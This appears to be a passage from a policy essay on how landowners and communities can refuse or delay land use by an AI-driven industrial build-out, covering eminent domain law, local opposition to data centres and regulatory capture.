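Secrecy can also fail on a very large site. Starting in 2018, a company backed by technology investors bought more than 50,000 acres in Solano County, California, for a new city, without revealing who was behind it. In 2023 it sued a group of landowners for $510 million, alleging that they had conspired to raise their prices. The landowners disputed this. AI systems could run many more buying companies at once, but landowners could use their own AI systems to spot the pattern in public land records.

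### From a right to refuse to a right to payment

Calabresi and Melamed treat hold-outs as one of the main reasons to replace a property rule with a liability rule. With eminent domain, the town could pay each owner in Guidacres $8,000 and build the park. But somebody has to estimate the $8,000. If the parcels were really worth $11,000 each to their owners, the town would be destroying $11 million of value to create a park worth $10 million. An owner who says her land is worth more to her than the official price may be bluffing, and a court can't easily tell.

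American legislatures limited landowners' power to block industry long before the railways. A water mill needs a dam, and the dam may flood the land upstream. Under the older common law, an owner whose land was flooded could sue repeatedly and could sometimes have the dam removed. Massachusetts passed a mill act in 1713 that let the mill owner keep the dam and pay for the damage, and many other states later did the same.

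The first mills to benefit from the mill acts mostly ground grain for their neighbours, often at prices fixed by law. In the nineteenth century, states extended the acts to textile mills and other private factories. Some state courts rejected this because they did not consider a factory run for private profit a public use. But in *Head v Amoskeag Manufacturing Co* (1885), the US Supreme Court upheld New Hampshire's act in favour of a cotton manufacturer whose dam had flooded a farmer's land. The Court treated the act as a reasonable way to settle conflicts between owners along the same river, any of whom could otherwise stop the others from using its power.

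In *The Transformation of American Law* (1977), the historian Morton Horwitz presents the mill acts as part of a wider shift in which courts and legislatures made landowners bear some of the costs of industrial growth. New Hampshire's act was more generous than this suggests, since it added 50 percent to the assessed damage, but the farmer still could not refuse.

In *Boomer*, a New York court made the same change for air pollution. If the neighbours had won an ordinary injunction, they could have sold the cement company permission to keep operating, and the company would have had reason to pay almost anything up to the value of its $45 million plant. The liability rule took away that bargaining power and entitled them only to compensation for the damage to their properties. By later accounts, the company paid them about $710,000, nearly four times the trial court's first estimate but under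 2 percent of its investment in the plant.

Calabresi and Melamed also describe a rule under which neighbours can close a polluting business if they pay for its losses. An Arizona court ordered something similar in 1972, after a developer had built a retirement town close to a cattle feedlot. The feedlot had to move, but the developer had to cover the cost. Under such a rule, people living near a robot factory would have the right to close it but could almost never afford to do so.

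### How a taking works in the United States

Both federal and state law can give companies the power to take land by eminent domain. A company with a federal certificate for an interstate gas pipeline can take land along the route, and state laws give similar powers to electric utilities and railways. Data-centre companies don't have this power themselves, as News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio farmers fear new proposal would allow data centers to take property* notes, but many of the utilities that serve them do. The builder in Utah could likewise get land for its line through a utility, but not for its factory.

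The utility usually starts by making the owner an offer. If the owner turns it down, the utility must show a court that it needs the land for a public use. In Ohio, it must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not (Fleeson, Little and Glass, 2026, *H.B. 710 Bill Analysis*). The court then decides what the owner should receive.

The US Supreme Court has interpreted "public use" broadly. In *Berman v Parker* (1954), it let Washington, DC, take a department store in good condition because the store stood in a slum that the city wanted to clear, even though private developers would get some of the land. In *Hawaii Housing Authority v Midkiff* (1984), it let Hawaii force large landlords to sell to their tenants because a few owners held most of the private land. Under a similar law, the Utah rancher could lose her title even if she leased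 the valley instead of selling it.

*Kelo v City of New London* (2005) extended this reasoning to economic development. New London, a struggling city in Connecticut, wanted offices, a hotel and new homes beside a research centre that the drug company Pfizer was building. Susette Kelo and eight other owners refused to sell. The court ruled against them five to four. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that creating jobs and tax revenue was a legitimate public purpose, and that judges should defer to a carefully considered city plan. Justice O'Connor warned in dissent that almost any property could now be taken and given to someone who would use it more productively. Her warning is especially relevant to an industrial expansion, in which a great deal of land might be worth more as a factory site. The New London plan failed. Pfizer announced in 2009 that it was leaving, and the development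 site stayed empty for more than a decade.

In 1981 Michigan's highest court let Detroit take and clear the Poletown neighbourhood, home to about 4,200 people, for a General Motors plant. The city argued mainly that the plant would provide some 6,000 jobs. The court overruled that decision in 2004. An automated factory could promise very few jobs, so a city that wanted to take land for one would have to rely on arguments about tax revenue or national security.

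The owner normally receives fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. If the taking covers only part of a property, she also receives compensation for damage to the rest. The price usually excludes any increase in value from the project, so the owner gets no share of the builder's gain. It also doesn't compensate her for her attachment to the land or, in most states, for lost business profits.

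Official prices aren't always accurate either. Yun-chien Chang (2010) compared settlements in New York City between 1990 and 2002 with estimates of market value. He found that more than half of the owners received less than their property was worth, while about 40 percent received more. The study covered only owners who settled, so the results may not apply to those who went to court.

How long a taking delays a project depends largely on whether the builder can start before a court has settled the price. Many states allow this through a procedure called quick-take, in which the builder deposits its own estimate of the price with the court. The dispute over money then has little effect on the project, as a Virginia case shows. In 2018, a pipeline company took an easement, a right to use a strip of land, across a family's 560 acres. According to Space Daily's *In 2018, a gas pipeline company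 took an easement* (2026), a jury eventually awarded the family $523,000, but the company kept its right to use the land.

### What the states changed after *Kelo*

*Kelo* was extremely unpopular, and about 45 states passed laws in response. Ilya Somin's *The Limits of Backlash* (2009) found that most of these laws would do little to prevent takings like the one in New London. Many still let cities take "blighted" property, and defined blight so loosely that it could cover almost any neighbourhood. Others, such as Florida's, restricted takings substantially.

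López, Jewell and Campbell (2009), in *Pass a Law, Any Law, Fast!*, found that states with more valuable housing construction tended to pass stronger restrictions, and to pass them sooner. This is some evidence against the view that governments weaken property rights whenever builders want land badly enough. But the people these laws protected were mostly voters who feared losing their own homes, and they might have less influence in an economy that no longer needed their work.

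Stronger restrictions on eminent domain do not seem to have hurt state economies much. In *Do Restrictions on Eminent Domain Harm Economic Development?*, Carpenter and Ross (2010) compared building permits, construction jobs and property-tax revenue before and after the reforms and found no sign of harm. Both researchers worked at the Institute for Justice, the law firm that had represented Kelo. Their finding is still plausible, because most developers can build somewhere else.

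Some states also raised the compensation owed for taking property. Michigan now requires 125 percent of market value for a person's main home, and Missouri requires 150 percent for some land that a family has owned for at least 50 years.

The reforms did much less for owners in the path of a power line. In 2012, about 75 percent of Virginia's voters approved a constitutional amendment that bars takings whose primary purpose is private gain, jobs, tax revenue or economic development. The amendment also requires compensation for lost profits and lost access. But it expressly allows utilities and railways to take land for their authorised services. Virginia therefore gives strong protection to an owner who refuses to sell land for a factory, but very little to one whose field is needed for the factory's power line.

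### Power lines and railways

This difference already matters for data centres. CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home* reports that Georgia Power says it must acquire more than 300 parcels, including homes, for a new transmission line, and links the line to demand from AI data centres. If the company relied on voluntary sales alone, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of completing the route, even if each owner were 99 percent likely to agree. Georgia law lets electric utilities condemn land for such lines, so most owners will end up bargaining over the price.

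A railway dispute in the same state shows how a court is likely to treat them. The Sandersville Railroad wants a strip 200 feet wide and 4.5 miles long near the town of Sparta for a branch line to a rock quarry and other users. It reached agreements for at least half of the 18 parcels it needed, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The remaining owners fought the taking, arguing that the line would mainly benefit private businesses. Georgia's Public Service Commission approved the taking, and a judge agreed in February 2025 but kept construction frozen (Amy 2025, *Judge rules Georgia railroad can seize land as landowners vow to fight*).

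The Georgia Court of Appeals also sided with the railroad in April 2026. The owners' lawyers said they would ask the court to reconsider and then, if necessary, go to the Georgia Supreme Court (Institute for Justice, *Appeals Court Sides with Railroad Company in Eminent Domain Fight*, 2026). The owners had lost at every stage but had held up construction for more than a year after the judge's decision.

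Owners sometimes win in court. In Colorado, the utility Xcel Energy wanted a 550-foot right of way across a farm to connect two wind farms to a $1.7 billion transmission line. The wind farms would provide more than 1,000 megawatts, enough for about 300,000 homes. A district judge ruled that Xcel had no power to condemn the strip and had acted in bad faith. *A judge told Xcel it couldn't condemn a farmer's land* (Jaffe, 2026) reported in August that the company had appealed directly to the state's Supreme Court, arguing that the case was too important to wait for the normal appeals process.

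This is a nearly ideal position for a hold-out, because most of the system already exists and a strip shorter than two football fields separates the wind farms from their customers. But the ruling depended on whether Colorado law gives utilities this power for lines that connect renewable generators, so even if the Supreme Court agreed with the judge, the legislature could change the law.

A Kentucky judge also stopped a utility from taking part of a college's forest for a high-voltage line, according to WBON-TV's *Judge rules in favor of Berea College, strikes down eminent domain lawsuit*. Both victories show that courts check whether a utility is entitled to the land it wants, though neither involved a data centre.

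### Caroline County's water intake

Virginia's constitutional amendment is at issue in a dispute over water. Cory Garrett grows grain on 143 acres beside the Rappahannock River in Caroline County. In May 2024 the county offered him about $7,000 an acre for 11 acres of riverfront and gave him a week to decide, according to AgWeb's *Farmer Fights Eminent Domain, Rejects Government Land Seizure*. The county wanted the land for a water intake that would supply homes and businesses through a 35-mile pipeline. Garrett refused. He said the county's right of way would stop his irrigation machine from making a full turn, so losing the 11 acres would also damage the rest of the field.

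The county's supervisors voted 6–0 in June 2024 to condemn the land. In July they filed a certificate of take, which in Virginia can transfer title before a court sets the final price. The county relied on a state law that lets local governments take land for water systems, and said its residents needed the water.

Garrett's lawyer, Joshua Baker, asked the county's circuit court to cancel the taking. Fredericksburg Free Press' *Take that* (2024) describes his two main arguments. One was that the project's real purpose was economic growth, particularly attracting data centres, which the constitution does not count as a public use. The county's figures assigned 33 percent of the water to industrial buildings. Its administrator had told a meeting about data centres that without them "it will be a long time before we get to the river", because the county would not have the revenue to pay for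 the project.

Baker also argued that the county was taking land for a project it might never build. Virginia courts require a public use to be "fixed and definite", and the county had no design, funding or permits for the pipeline.

Since then the county has made that argument harder to win. After the public and a state senator objected, it removed "industrial cooling" from its permit application and cut the maximum withdrawal from nearly 14 million gallons a day to 9 million. Fredericksburg Free Press' *DEQ approves Caroline's application for Rappahannock River withdrawal* (2025) reported that the state's environmental agency approved the smaller project in November 2025 and limited the water to public supply. Garrett's case still had no hearing date in early December. In June 2026, according to Fredericksburg Free Press' *VMRC approves Caroline's water intake facility along the Rappahannock*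 (2026), the state's marine commission voted 8–0 to let the county build the intake on the land, although 206 of the 209 public comments opposed the project.

The Rappahannock Tribe may have a better chance of stopping the withdrawal. It argues that taking so much water would violate its rights to fish, oyster and gather under the Treaty of Middle Plantation, which its leaders made with the English Crown in the seventeenth century. A Virginia judge ruled in June 2026 that the tribe could present these claims in its appeal against the water permit, according to Fredericksburg Free Press' *Judge rules Rappahannock Tribe's appeal of Caroline water permit can move forward* (2026). The judge has not decided whether they are correct.

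Garrett's refusal and the public opposition around it appear to have changed what the water can be used for, but he has not got his land back. The restriction on the water's use may also matter less than it seems, because supplying homes with river water could free other water for data centres.

### The Ohio proposal

Ohio gives owners more power to delay a project than most states do. If an owner rejects a utility's offer, the utility generally can't begin construction until the court case ends, even after a judge has agreed that it needs the land. The Ohio Business Roundtable, a trade group, wants to change this. It had already argued that slow approvals were delaying energy projects at a time when the state's electricity demand could grow by 50 percent by 2034, mostly because of large users such as data centres (WYSO, 2025).

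In June 2026 the Roundtable proposed a system it calls "deposit and build". Once a court had accepted that the project was a public use and that the land was needed, the utility could deposit money and start work while the owner still disputed the price. The Roundtable told News 5 Cleveland that 45 other states have a similar system. The Ohio Farm Bureau objected that farmers could lose their land and wait months or years to be paid, and it feared that data-centre developers might eventually use the procedure. A Roundtable representative replied that a data centre itself would not really count as a public use, but that the infrastructure serving one was "an open question".

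The dispute grew in November, after Ohio voters had rejected data centres in every local ballot measure on the issue. Trau (2026), in *Leaked bill could allow Ohio data centers to seize land*, reported on a draft bill that would expand the power to take land. Raw Story's *Farmers gear up for war over leaked bill* (2026) says the draft would widen the definition of a "public utility", and that farmers feared energy developers could use it to take land for data centres. The main limit on a factory builder is that it lacks eminent domain of its own, and such a change could get around that limit. No lawmaker had introduced the bill by 18 November, according to Kasler (2026), in *Ohio farm group*, so it had not changed anyone's rights.

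By contrast, another Ohio bill, H.B. 710, introduced in February 2026, would ban eminent domain for the site of a new data centre. It would allow a new data centre on prime farmland only if the owner sold voluntarily and the county commissioners approved. It would not stop a utility from taking land for a line to the data centre. The bill will expire if the legislature does not pass it before its two-year session ends in December.

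Some opponents of forced sales do not want to limit data centres. The Buckeye Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, told Ohio lawmakers to keep the tax exemption for data-centre equipment, avoid barriers that would send projects elsewhere, and reject eminent domain for private development.

### How much a refusal is worth

If a landowner refuses to sell a site for a factory, the factory is built elsewhere, at least while other sites remain. An owner in the path of a power line can usually delay the project and make it more expensive, but she can stop it only if nobody has the legal power to take her land.

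The power to delay could become very valuable in a fast expansion. Suppose a $1 billion factory would earn 70 percent a year but can't operate without the power line. Each month of delay would cost about $58 million. An owner whose strip of land is worth $20,000 could hold up the project for six months by using her ordinary right to a hearing, so the builder might pay her up to $350 million to settle. If the builder could generate power on the site in the meantime, it would pay her no more than the extra cost of doing so.

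A system like "deposit and build" would remove most of this bargaining power while leaving the owner's right to compensation unchanged. Even if every strip cost ten times its market value, land would still be a small part of the cost of most lines, so builders could easily afford to be generous. They would gain much more from starting early than from paying less, so they would probably lobby for quick-take in states that lacked it.

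Owners of land wanted for factories are safer for now, because builders would have to persuade states to allow takings like Poletown again. Only about a dozen states responded to *Kelo* by amending their constitutions. Where the limits are in ordinary statutes, and the state's courts have not found similar limits in its constitution, the legislature could repeal them by a simple majority once builders began to run out of other sites.

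## When a community refuses permission

Even if an owner is willing to sell her land, her neighbours can block a factory through their local government. The best current test of this power is the dispute over AI data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. The data centres' builders are rich, in a hurry, and supported by the president. According to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), the largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI this year.

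### Who can refuse a data centre

A developer usually starts by buying options on farmland and asking the local utility how much power it can supply. Most farmland isn't zoned for industry, so the developer asks the local government to rezone it or grant a special permit. The elected council or county board votes after a public hearing. In some states, residents who dislike the result can force a referendum.

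| Step | Who decides | How free they are to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the site | Each owner | Completely free |
| Rezoning | Council or county board | Very free, because this is a political decision |
| Site plan and building permits | Local officials | Not very free if the plans meet published standards |
| Electricity | The utility and often a state commission | They can rarely refuse outright, but can make the developer wait or pay for new lines |
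| Water | The water utility or state water office | Depends on the local supply |
| Air permits for generators | The state environmental agency | Not very free if emissions are within the limits |
| Building on federal land | The agency that manages it | Very free |

Many projects on private land need no major federal approval, which makes the rezoning vote the most important one.

A community that refuses permission usually owes no compensation, even for blocking a $10 billion project, though a county would have to pay market value to take the land itself. The US Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926. Since 1992 it has required compensation when a regulation leaves land with no economic use, but a farmer who can't sell to a data-centre company can still grow corn. In 2002 the court ruled that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation.

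### How many projects communities have stopped

The three organisations that publish the main counts all have a commercial interest in the subject. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) describes Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, as a climate company that runs a cancellation tracker. Heatmap Pro sells information about local opposition to energy projects and data centres. Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, sells detailed versions of its reports, including *Q1 2026*. Its second-quarter figures appear in *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026), and Relae's third-quarter figures appear in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026).

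| Counter | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September | Cancelled | – | $130 billion |

The last two rows cover the same three months, but one value is twice the other. Heatmap Pro surveys public officials and searches regulatory filings and local news. Only about 60 percent of projects disclose their expected cost, so any dollar total is uncertain, and Heatmap thinks its own is probably too low.

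Project cancellations are rising. Relae counted seven in the third quarter of 2025 and 16 a year later. Local governments formally rejected seven of those 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap found that more investment was lost in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, and that about half of the projects that met local opposition this year were eventually cancelled.

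The share of the industry this represents is harder to estimate. Heatmap Pro's total for the year so far, $260 billion, isn't comparable with the $800 billion that the largest companies plan to spend, because the cost of a cancelled campus would have been spread over several years and the $800 billion includes spending on projects approved long ago. Developers also propose many data centres that they would never have built, and sometimes apply in several places for a single project.

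Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity. Analysts at BloombergNEF expect American data centres to need 106 gigawatts by 2035, so the cancelled projects came to about 4 percent of the forecast. If capacity rose in line with Heatmap Pro's dollar figures, cancellations in the first nine months of 2026 would add at least another 9 percent. Local opposition is now a serious problem for the industry, but it has not come close to stopping it.

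### Pauses, bans and ballots

Many communities have adopted moratoriums, which temporarily ban new projects, instead of considering each project separately. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to adopt one, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Officials mostly wanted time to write standards, so these moratoriums may lead to conditions and fees rather than permanent bans.

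State governments followed. In July, New York's governor halted new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. Data Center Watch called this the first statewide moratorium in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). It lasts up to a year, according to *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (Associated Press, 2026). Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium earlier, but the governor vetoed it.

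Texas was more surprising, because it has long competed hard for industry. In August, Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals of new data centres until the state had audited planned projects, citing the risk to the electricity supply (KSL, *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*). About 300 large data centres could face delays, but many others fell outside the order (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). In September he extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).

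Voters in ten states faced 41 local measures on data centres in the November elections, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The article also quotes a Bloomberg headline, according to which only one town voted in favour of data centres. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Economics count of 46 measures that had passed or were about to, at least 17 of them outright bans on large data centres.

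In Ohio, a campaign called Conserve Ohio supported charter measures in ten cities and villages to restrict very large data centres. Ruddock (2026) reported in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that all ten passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote. A charter works like a local constitution, so a council that later wanted the tax revenue could not repeal a measure without asking voters again.

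Voters in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas also elected governors who had promised to stop or pause data-centre construction statewide. Stock and Thornton report that about 40 percent of the country's pending data-centre capacity is in states whose new governors made such promises. The governors may not keep their promises, and some will need their legislatures' support.

These results count against Binder's argument that competition between states makes refusal pointless. States have become less eager to compete for data centres as the industry has grown. Bernard, who tracks legislation for an environmental justice group, found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) that bills creating or increasing incentives fell from about 32 percent of data-centre bills in his 2025 review to 11 percent in the 2026 sessions. But while 40 percent of pending capacity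 is in states that may pause, the other 60 percent is in states whose new governors have not promised to.

### Chandler and Saline

Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, already restricted data centres because residents had complained about noise from existing ones. In 2025 a developer wanted to replace an office building there with an AI data centre. Kyrsten Sinema, a former US senator who was lobbying for the industry, told the city's planning commission that the federal government would soon override local decisions, so Chandler should approve the project while it could still set terms. The city council rejected the project 7–0 that December. A year later, cities and states were still refusing data centres, so her warning had not come true.

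Saline Township, a farming community of about 3,000 people in Michigan, also refused, but did not stop the project. The developer Related Digital wanted to build a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle on 575 acres of farmland. In September 2025 the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the land. Related Digital sued within days, joined by the landowners who wanted to sell. They argued that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land. Michigan law bars a local government from completely prohibiting a land use if the area has a demonstrated need for it and a suitable site exists.

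The board settled in October. It let the project proceed in return for about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local projects, along with limits on noise and water use. Construction soon began on what Fortune (2026) describes as a $16 billion data centre. The payment was less than 0.1% of that investment, an even smaller share than the cement company paid its neighbours in *Boomer*. Fighting on would have been expensive for such a small township, and if the township had lost, the developer might have been able to build without those conditions.

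In Saline, property rights helped the builder, because the owners wanted to sell their farmland for a high price and their neighbours were trying to stop them. Strong property rights make it easier for an owner to refuse a factory, but they can also make it harder for a community to refuse one.

Other developers use similar pressure. Planetizen's *Data center developers are using lawsuits, cash offers to ‘overwhelm’ rural America* (2026) summarises a joint investigation of their methods by newsrooms in Oregon, Pennsylvania, Michigan, New Jersey and Alabama. At least four New Jersey towns faced legal threats after rejecting data centres. Some Michigan officials said nondisclosure agreements prevented them from telling residents what companies planned to build. In Hazle, Pennsylvania, a developer offered every household $10,000 if the community accepted a data centre.

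If Hazle has about 4,000 households, that offer would cost about $40 million, a small fraction of the cost of a large campus. The money would also go to the people who live with the noise, not only to the landowner. But neighbours who want the money can still outvote residents who object to the project.

### How states can override local refusals

States give American cities and counties their zoning powers and can usually take them back, which is called preemption. A 2025 West Virginia law prevents local governments from applying their zoning and noise rules to large data centres that the state has certified, so a county can lose its power to refuse one. The host county also gets only 30 percent of the property tax from the data centre, so it loses most of the income that might have made the project worth accepting.

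Other states have overridden local refusals of housing and renewable energy. Since 2024, for example, Michigan's utility commission has been able to approve large solar and wind farms that local governments oppose. But Christian Britschgi argues in Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) that preemption is unlikely to help data centres because they are so unpopular. The November results support him, since a governor who has promised a statewide pause is unlikely to force a project on an unwilling town.

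A dispute in Texas may test the limits of local power. San Marcos became the first city in the state to exclude data centres through its zoning, and a state senator promised to challenge the decision (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). Even if the ban survives, a developer could buy land just outside the city, because Texas counties have almost no zoning powers.

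Public institutions can sometimes avoid local zoning without a new law. Ruddock describes how residents of Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, are fighting a data centre planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. State universities in Michigan are generally exempt from local zoning, so the residents may have to persuade the university itself. In Utah, the state authority's control over land use for the Stratos project has a similar effect.

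### What the federal government has done

The federal government has mostly tried to speed up its own approvals. In the 2025 order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, President Trump told agencies to exempt more data-centre work from environmental review, simplify permits for building in wetlands, and offer federal land. The order covers projects that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts, among others.

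The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The Army Corps of Engineers added data centres to a standing permit for commercial buildings that destroy up to half an acre of wetlands or streams. Neither step lets a developer ignore a county's zoning on private land. Local governments have much less power over federal sites, but a project there may still need power lines, water pipes and roads that cross land outside the site.

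The Supreme Court also made federal environmental review less of an obstacle. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal railway regulator had prepared a review of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court ruled that the regulator should have looked more closely at the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling 8–0. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that judges should give agencies "substantial deference" and that agencies don't have to study the effects of separate projects.

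So far the ruling has mattered more for railways, pipelines and mines than for data centres, because many data centres on private land never needed a federal review. It could matter much more to an industry that builds copies of itself, because an agency reviewing the first robot factory on federal land could argue that every later factory was a separate project. The ruling did not change other environmental laws, including the Endangered Species Act, which recently delayed deep-sea mining in the Pacific.

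The federal government could go further and override state moratoria. A week after the elections, Overcash (2026) argued in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the president already has the legal tools to do this and should use them quickly. Congress has a stronger claim to this power than the president. In 1996 it barred local governments from using zoning to prohibit mobile phone service, although they kept much of their control over where towers go. But some leading House Democrats have called for a national moratorium on new data centres, so a new federal law might favour the communities.

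### Whether refused projects die or move

The published totals don't show how many cancelled projects were later built elsewhere, but individual cases suggest that some developers change their plans. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex land for Project Blue, a large data centre that needed city water. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city, and switched to a cooling system that would use much less water. State regulators approved the project's electricity agreement that December.

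In October 2025, Microsoft dropped a plan for 244 acres in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would seek another site in the region. Three months later, the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant approved 15 more Microsoft data centres. Microsoft already owned land there, so it might have built them even if the Caledonia plan had gone ahead, but losing Caledonia did not make it leave the area.

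Developers are also learning to avoid hostile communities. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* describes a service from the company Milldam that studies social media, reactions to earlier projects and local political opinion to warn developers where opposition could cause expensive delays. AI systems could do this for every county in the country at once. Opposition would then push construction towards places where residents were more welcoming or less organised.

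To calculate how much a developer gains from having many possible sites, suppose each community has the same chance of refusing and decides independently.

| Chance that a community refuses | Average number of refusals before an approval | Chance that at least one of five applications succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 97 percent |
| 80 percent | 4 | 67 percent |
| 95 percent | 19 | 23 percent |

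About half of contested projects are now cancelled. At that rate, a developer that applied in five places would almost certainly get at least one approval. If it needed only one, it would withdraw the other applications, which could make opposition look more effective than it was. Refusals become a serious obstacle only when nearly every community refuses, or when a state refuses for all of its communities. Statewide moratoria therefore threaten developers far more than the same number of unconnected local bans.

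### Whether the same would happen in a much faster expansion

The data-centre disputes show that communities can still refuse a very wealthy industry that has the president's support. Opposition has grown along with construction, and TechSpot reports that Data Center Watch had identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states. An expansion that doubled every year would affect new communities much faster, and opposition might grow just as quickly.

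A pause would also set builders back more. If every state imposed a one-year moratorium, an industry doubling annually would lose one doubling and then resume growing at the same rate. Permanently slower procedures could matter more than a temporary ban, because they would make every doubling take longer.

Builders could afford to offer communities far more than they do now. If a $10 billion robot factory earned 70 percent of its cost each year, its owner could pay each of 4,000 households $1 million and recover the money in about seven months. Many towns that would refuse $10,000 per household might accept $1 million. Others would still refuse, but builders wouldn't need their land until land elsewhere ran short.

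Officials' fear of losing elections may also matter less later. Abbott widened his moratorium while running for re-election, but if Binder is right, governments in an automated economy would depend less on voters. The current disputes are therefore better evidence about the first years of an expansion than about later ones.

The new bans might not apply to robot factories. Most of them target large data centres. Many towns also have land already zoned for manufacturing, where a factory that met the published standards might not need a council vote. A town that wanted to keep robot factories out would have to change its rules early, because in most states a builder that has a permit and has done substantial work can finish the project despite a later ban.

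## Whether the industry would control its regulators

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. If that happened in an AI-directed expansion, landowners and communities could lose much of their influence without any change in their legal rights. Builders would have little need to fight referendums or repeal zoning laws if the officials who grant air permits, approve power-line routes and lease public land already favoured them.

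### Why small losses go unopposed

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but his article became the standard source for the idea. Stigler expected industries to ask governments for subsidies, fixed prices, limits on new competitors and rules that handicap substitutes. In the early 1930s, for example, when railways were losing freight to trucks, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

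Most voters would probably reject such rules if asked. Stigler's explanation for why the rules survive draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake (ProMarket, 2021).

Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to one firm and costs each of 150 million people $10. The public loses $1.5 billion, so the rule does $500 million more harm than good. The firm could spend hundreds of millions on lobbying and still profit. But anyone who spent an hour reading the rule would probably lose more than $10 worth of time. Even people who knew about the rule would do better to let others pay for the campaign against it, because if the campaign succeeded, they would save their $10 whether or not they had contributed.

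Electricity bills could easily spread the costs of an industrial expansion in this way. If a utility spent $600 million on power lines for robot factories and divided the cost among 5 million customers over 20 years, each would pay $6 a year before interest. Few people would go to a hearing over $6. The Utah rancher would have much more reason to go if one of those lines crossed her land, and farm groups already organise people in her position. In Stigler's own data, states where farmers owned more trucks set higher weight limits, which suggests that this can work. Builders would therefore find it easier to win favours that cost millions of people a little than favours that cost a few landowners a lot.

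ProMarket has also published criticism that Stigler's most famous line is overstated. When he tested his theory on the licensing of 11 occupations, only nine of the 22 effects he estimated were statistically significant, and he acknowledged the results were "not robust".

### How an industry gains influence

Stigler wrote that an industry obtains regulation by giving political parties the votes and resources they need. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries gives all ten a reason to fund an opponent, while the voters who benefit from the refusals may never notice. Campaign money can therefore influence politicians without changing any election result, if they vote the industry's way to keep it from funding their opponents.

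Companies can also reward officials with jobs. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, mention a federal communications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in several decisions that favoured the industry. Just over a year later, she left to become a vice-president at a company the agency regulated. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that she voted as she did to get the job, since companies also hire former officials for their knowledge of the rules.

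Regulators also need information that only the industry has. An agency deciding how close to houses a new kind of robot factory can be built will have to ask the company that designed it. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter describe in *Conclusion*, argues that this dependence can make decisions look biased towards industry even when the regulator is trying to serve the public. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a model in which a regulator that the industry can influence may be better than one it cannot, because the industry then has more reason to supply useful information.

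Officials may also adopt the industry's views, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. They then favor the industry without a bribe or the promise of a job, because they believe they are serving the public.

### Telling capture from persuasion

An agency that approves a power line may be captured, or it may simply be right that people need the electricity. To show capture, Carpenter and Moss want evidence of three things:

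- what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough that someone could prove it wrong
- a change in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Evidence that an industry benefited from regulation does not prove that it captured the regulator. In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law regulating railways, because the commission enforcing it would increasingly take the industry's side. Scholars have often treated his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction. In another supposed example, US radio regulators decided in 1927 not to open more frequencies to broadcasting. Historians blamed existing stations, which wanted to keep out competitors, but a later study found no evidence of improper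 pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the theory and evidence on revolving doors, threats against regulators and lobbying through information. Moss and Carpenter quote its conclusion that empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "is scarce". They thought this was still broadly true, but becoming less so.

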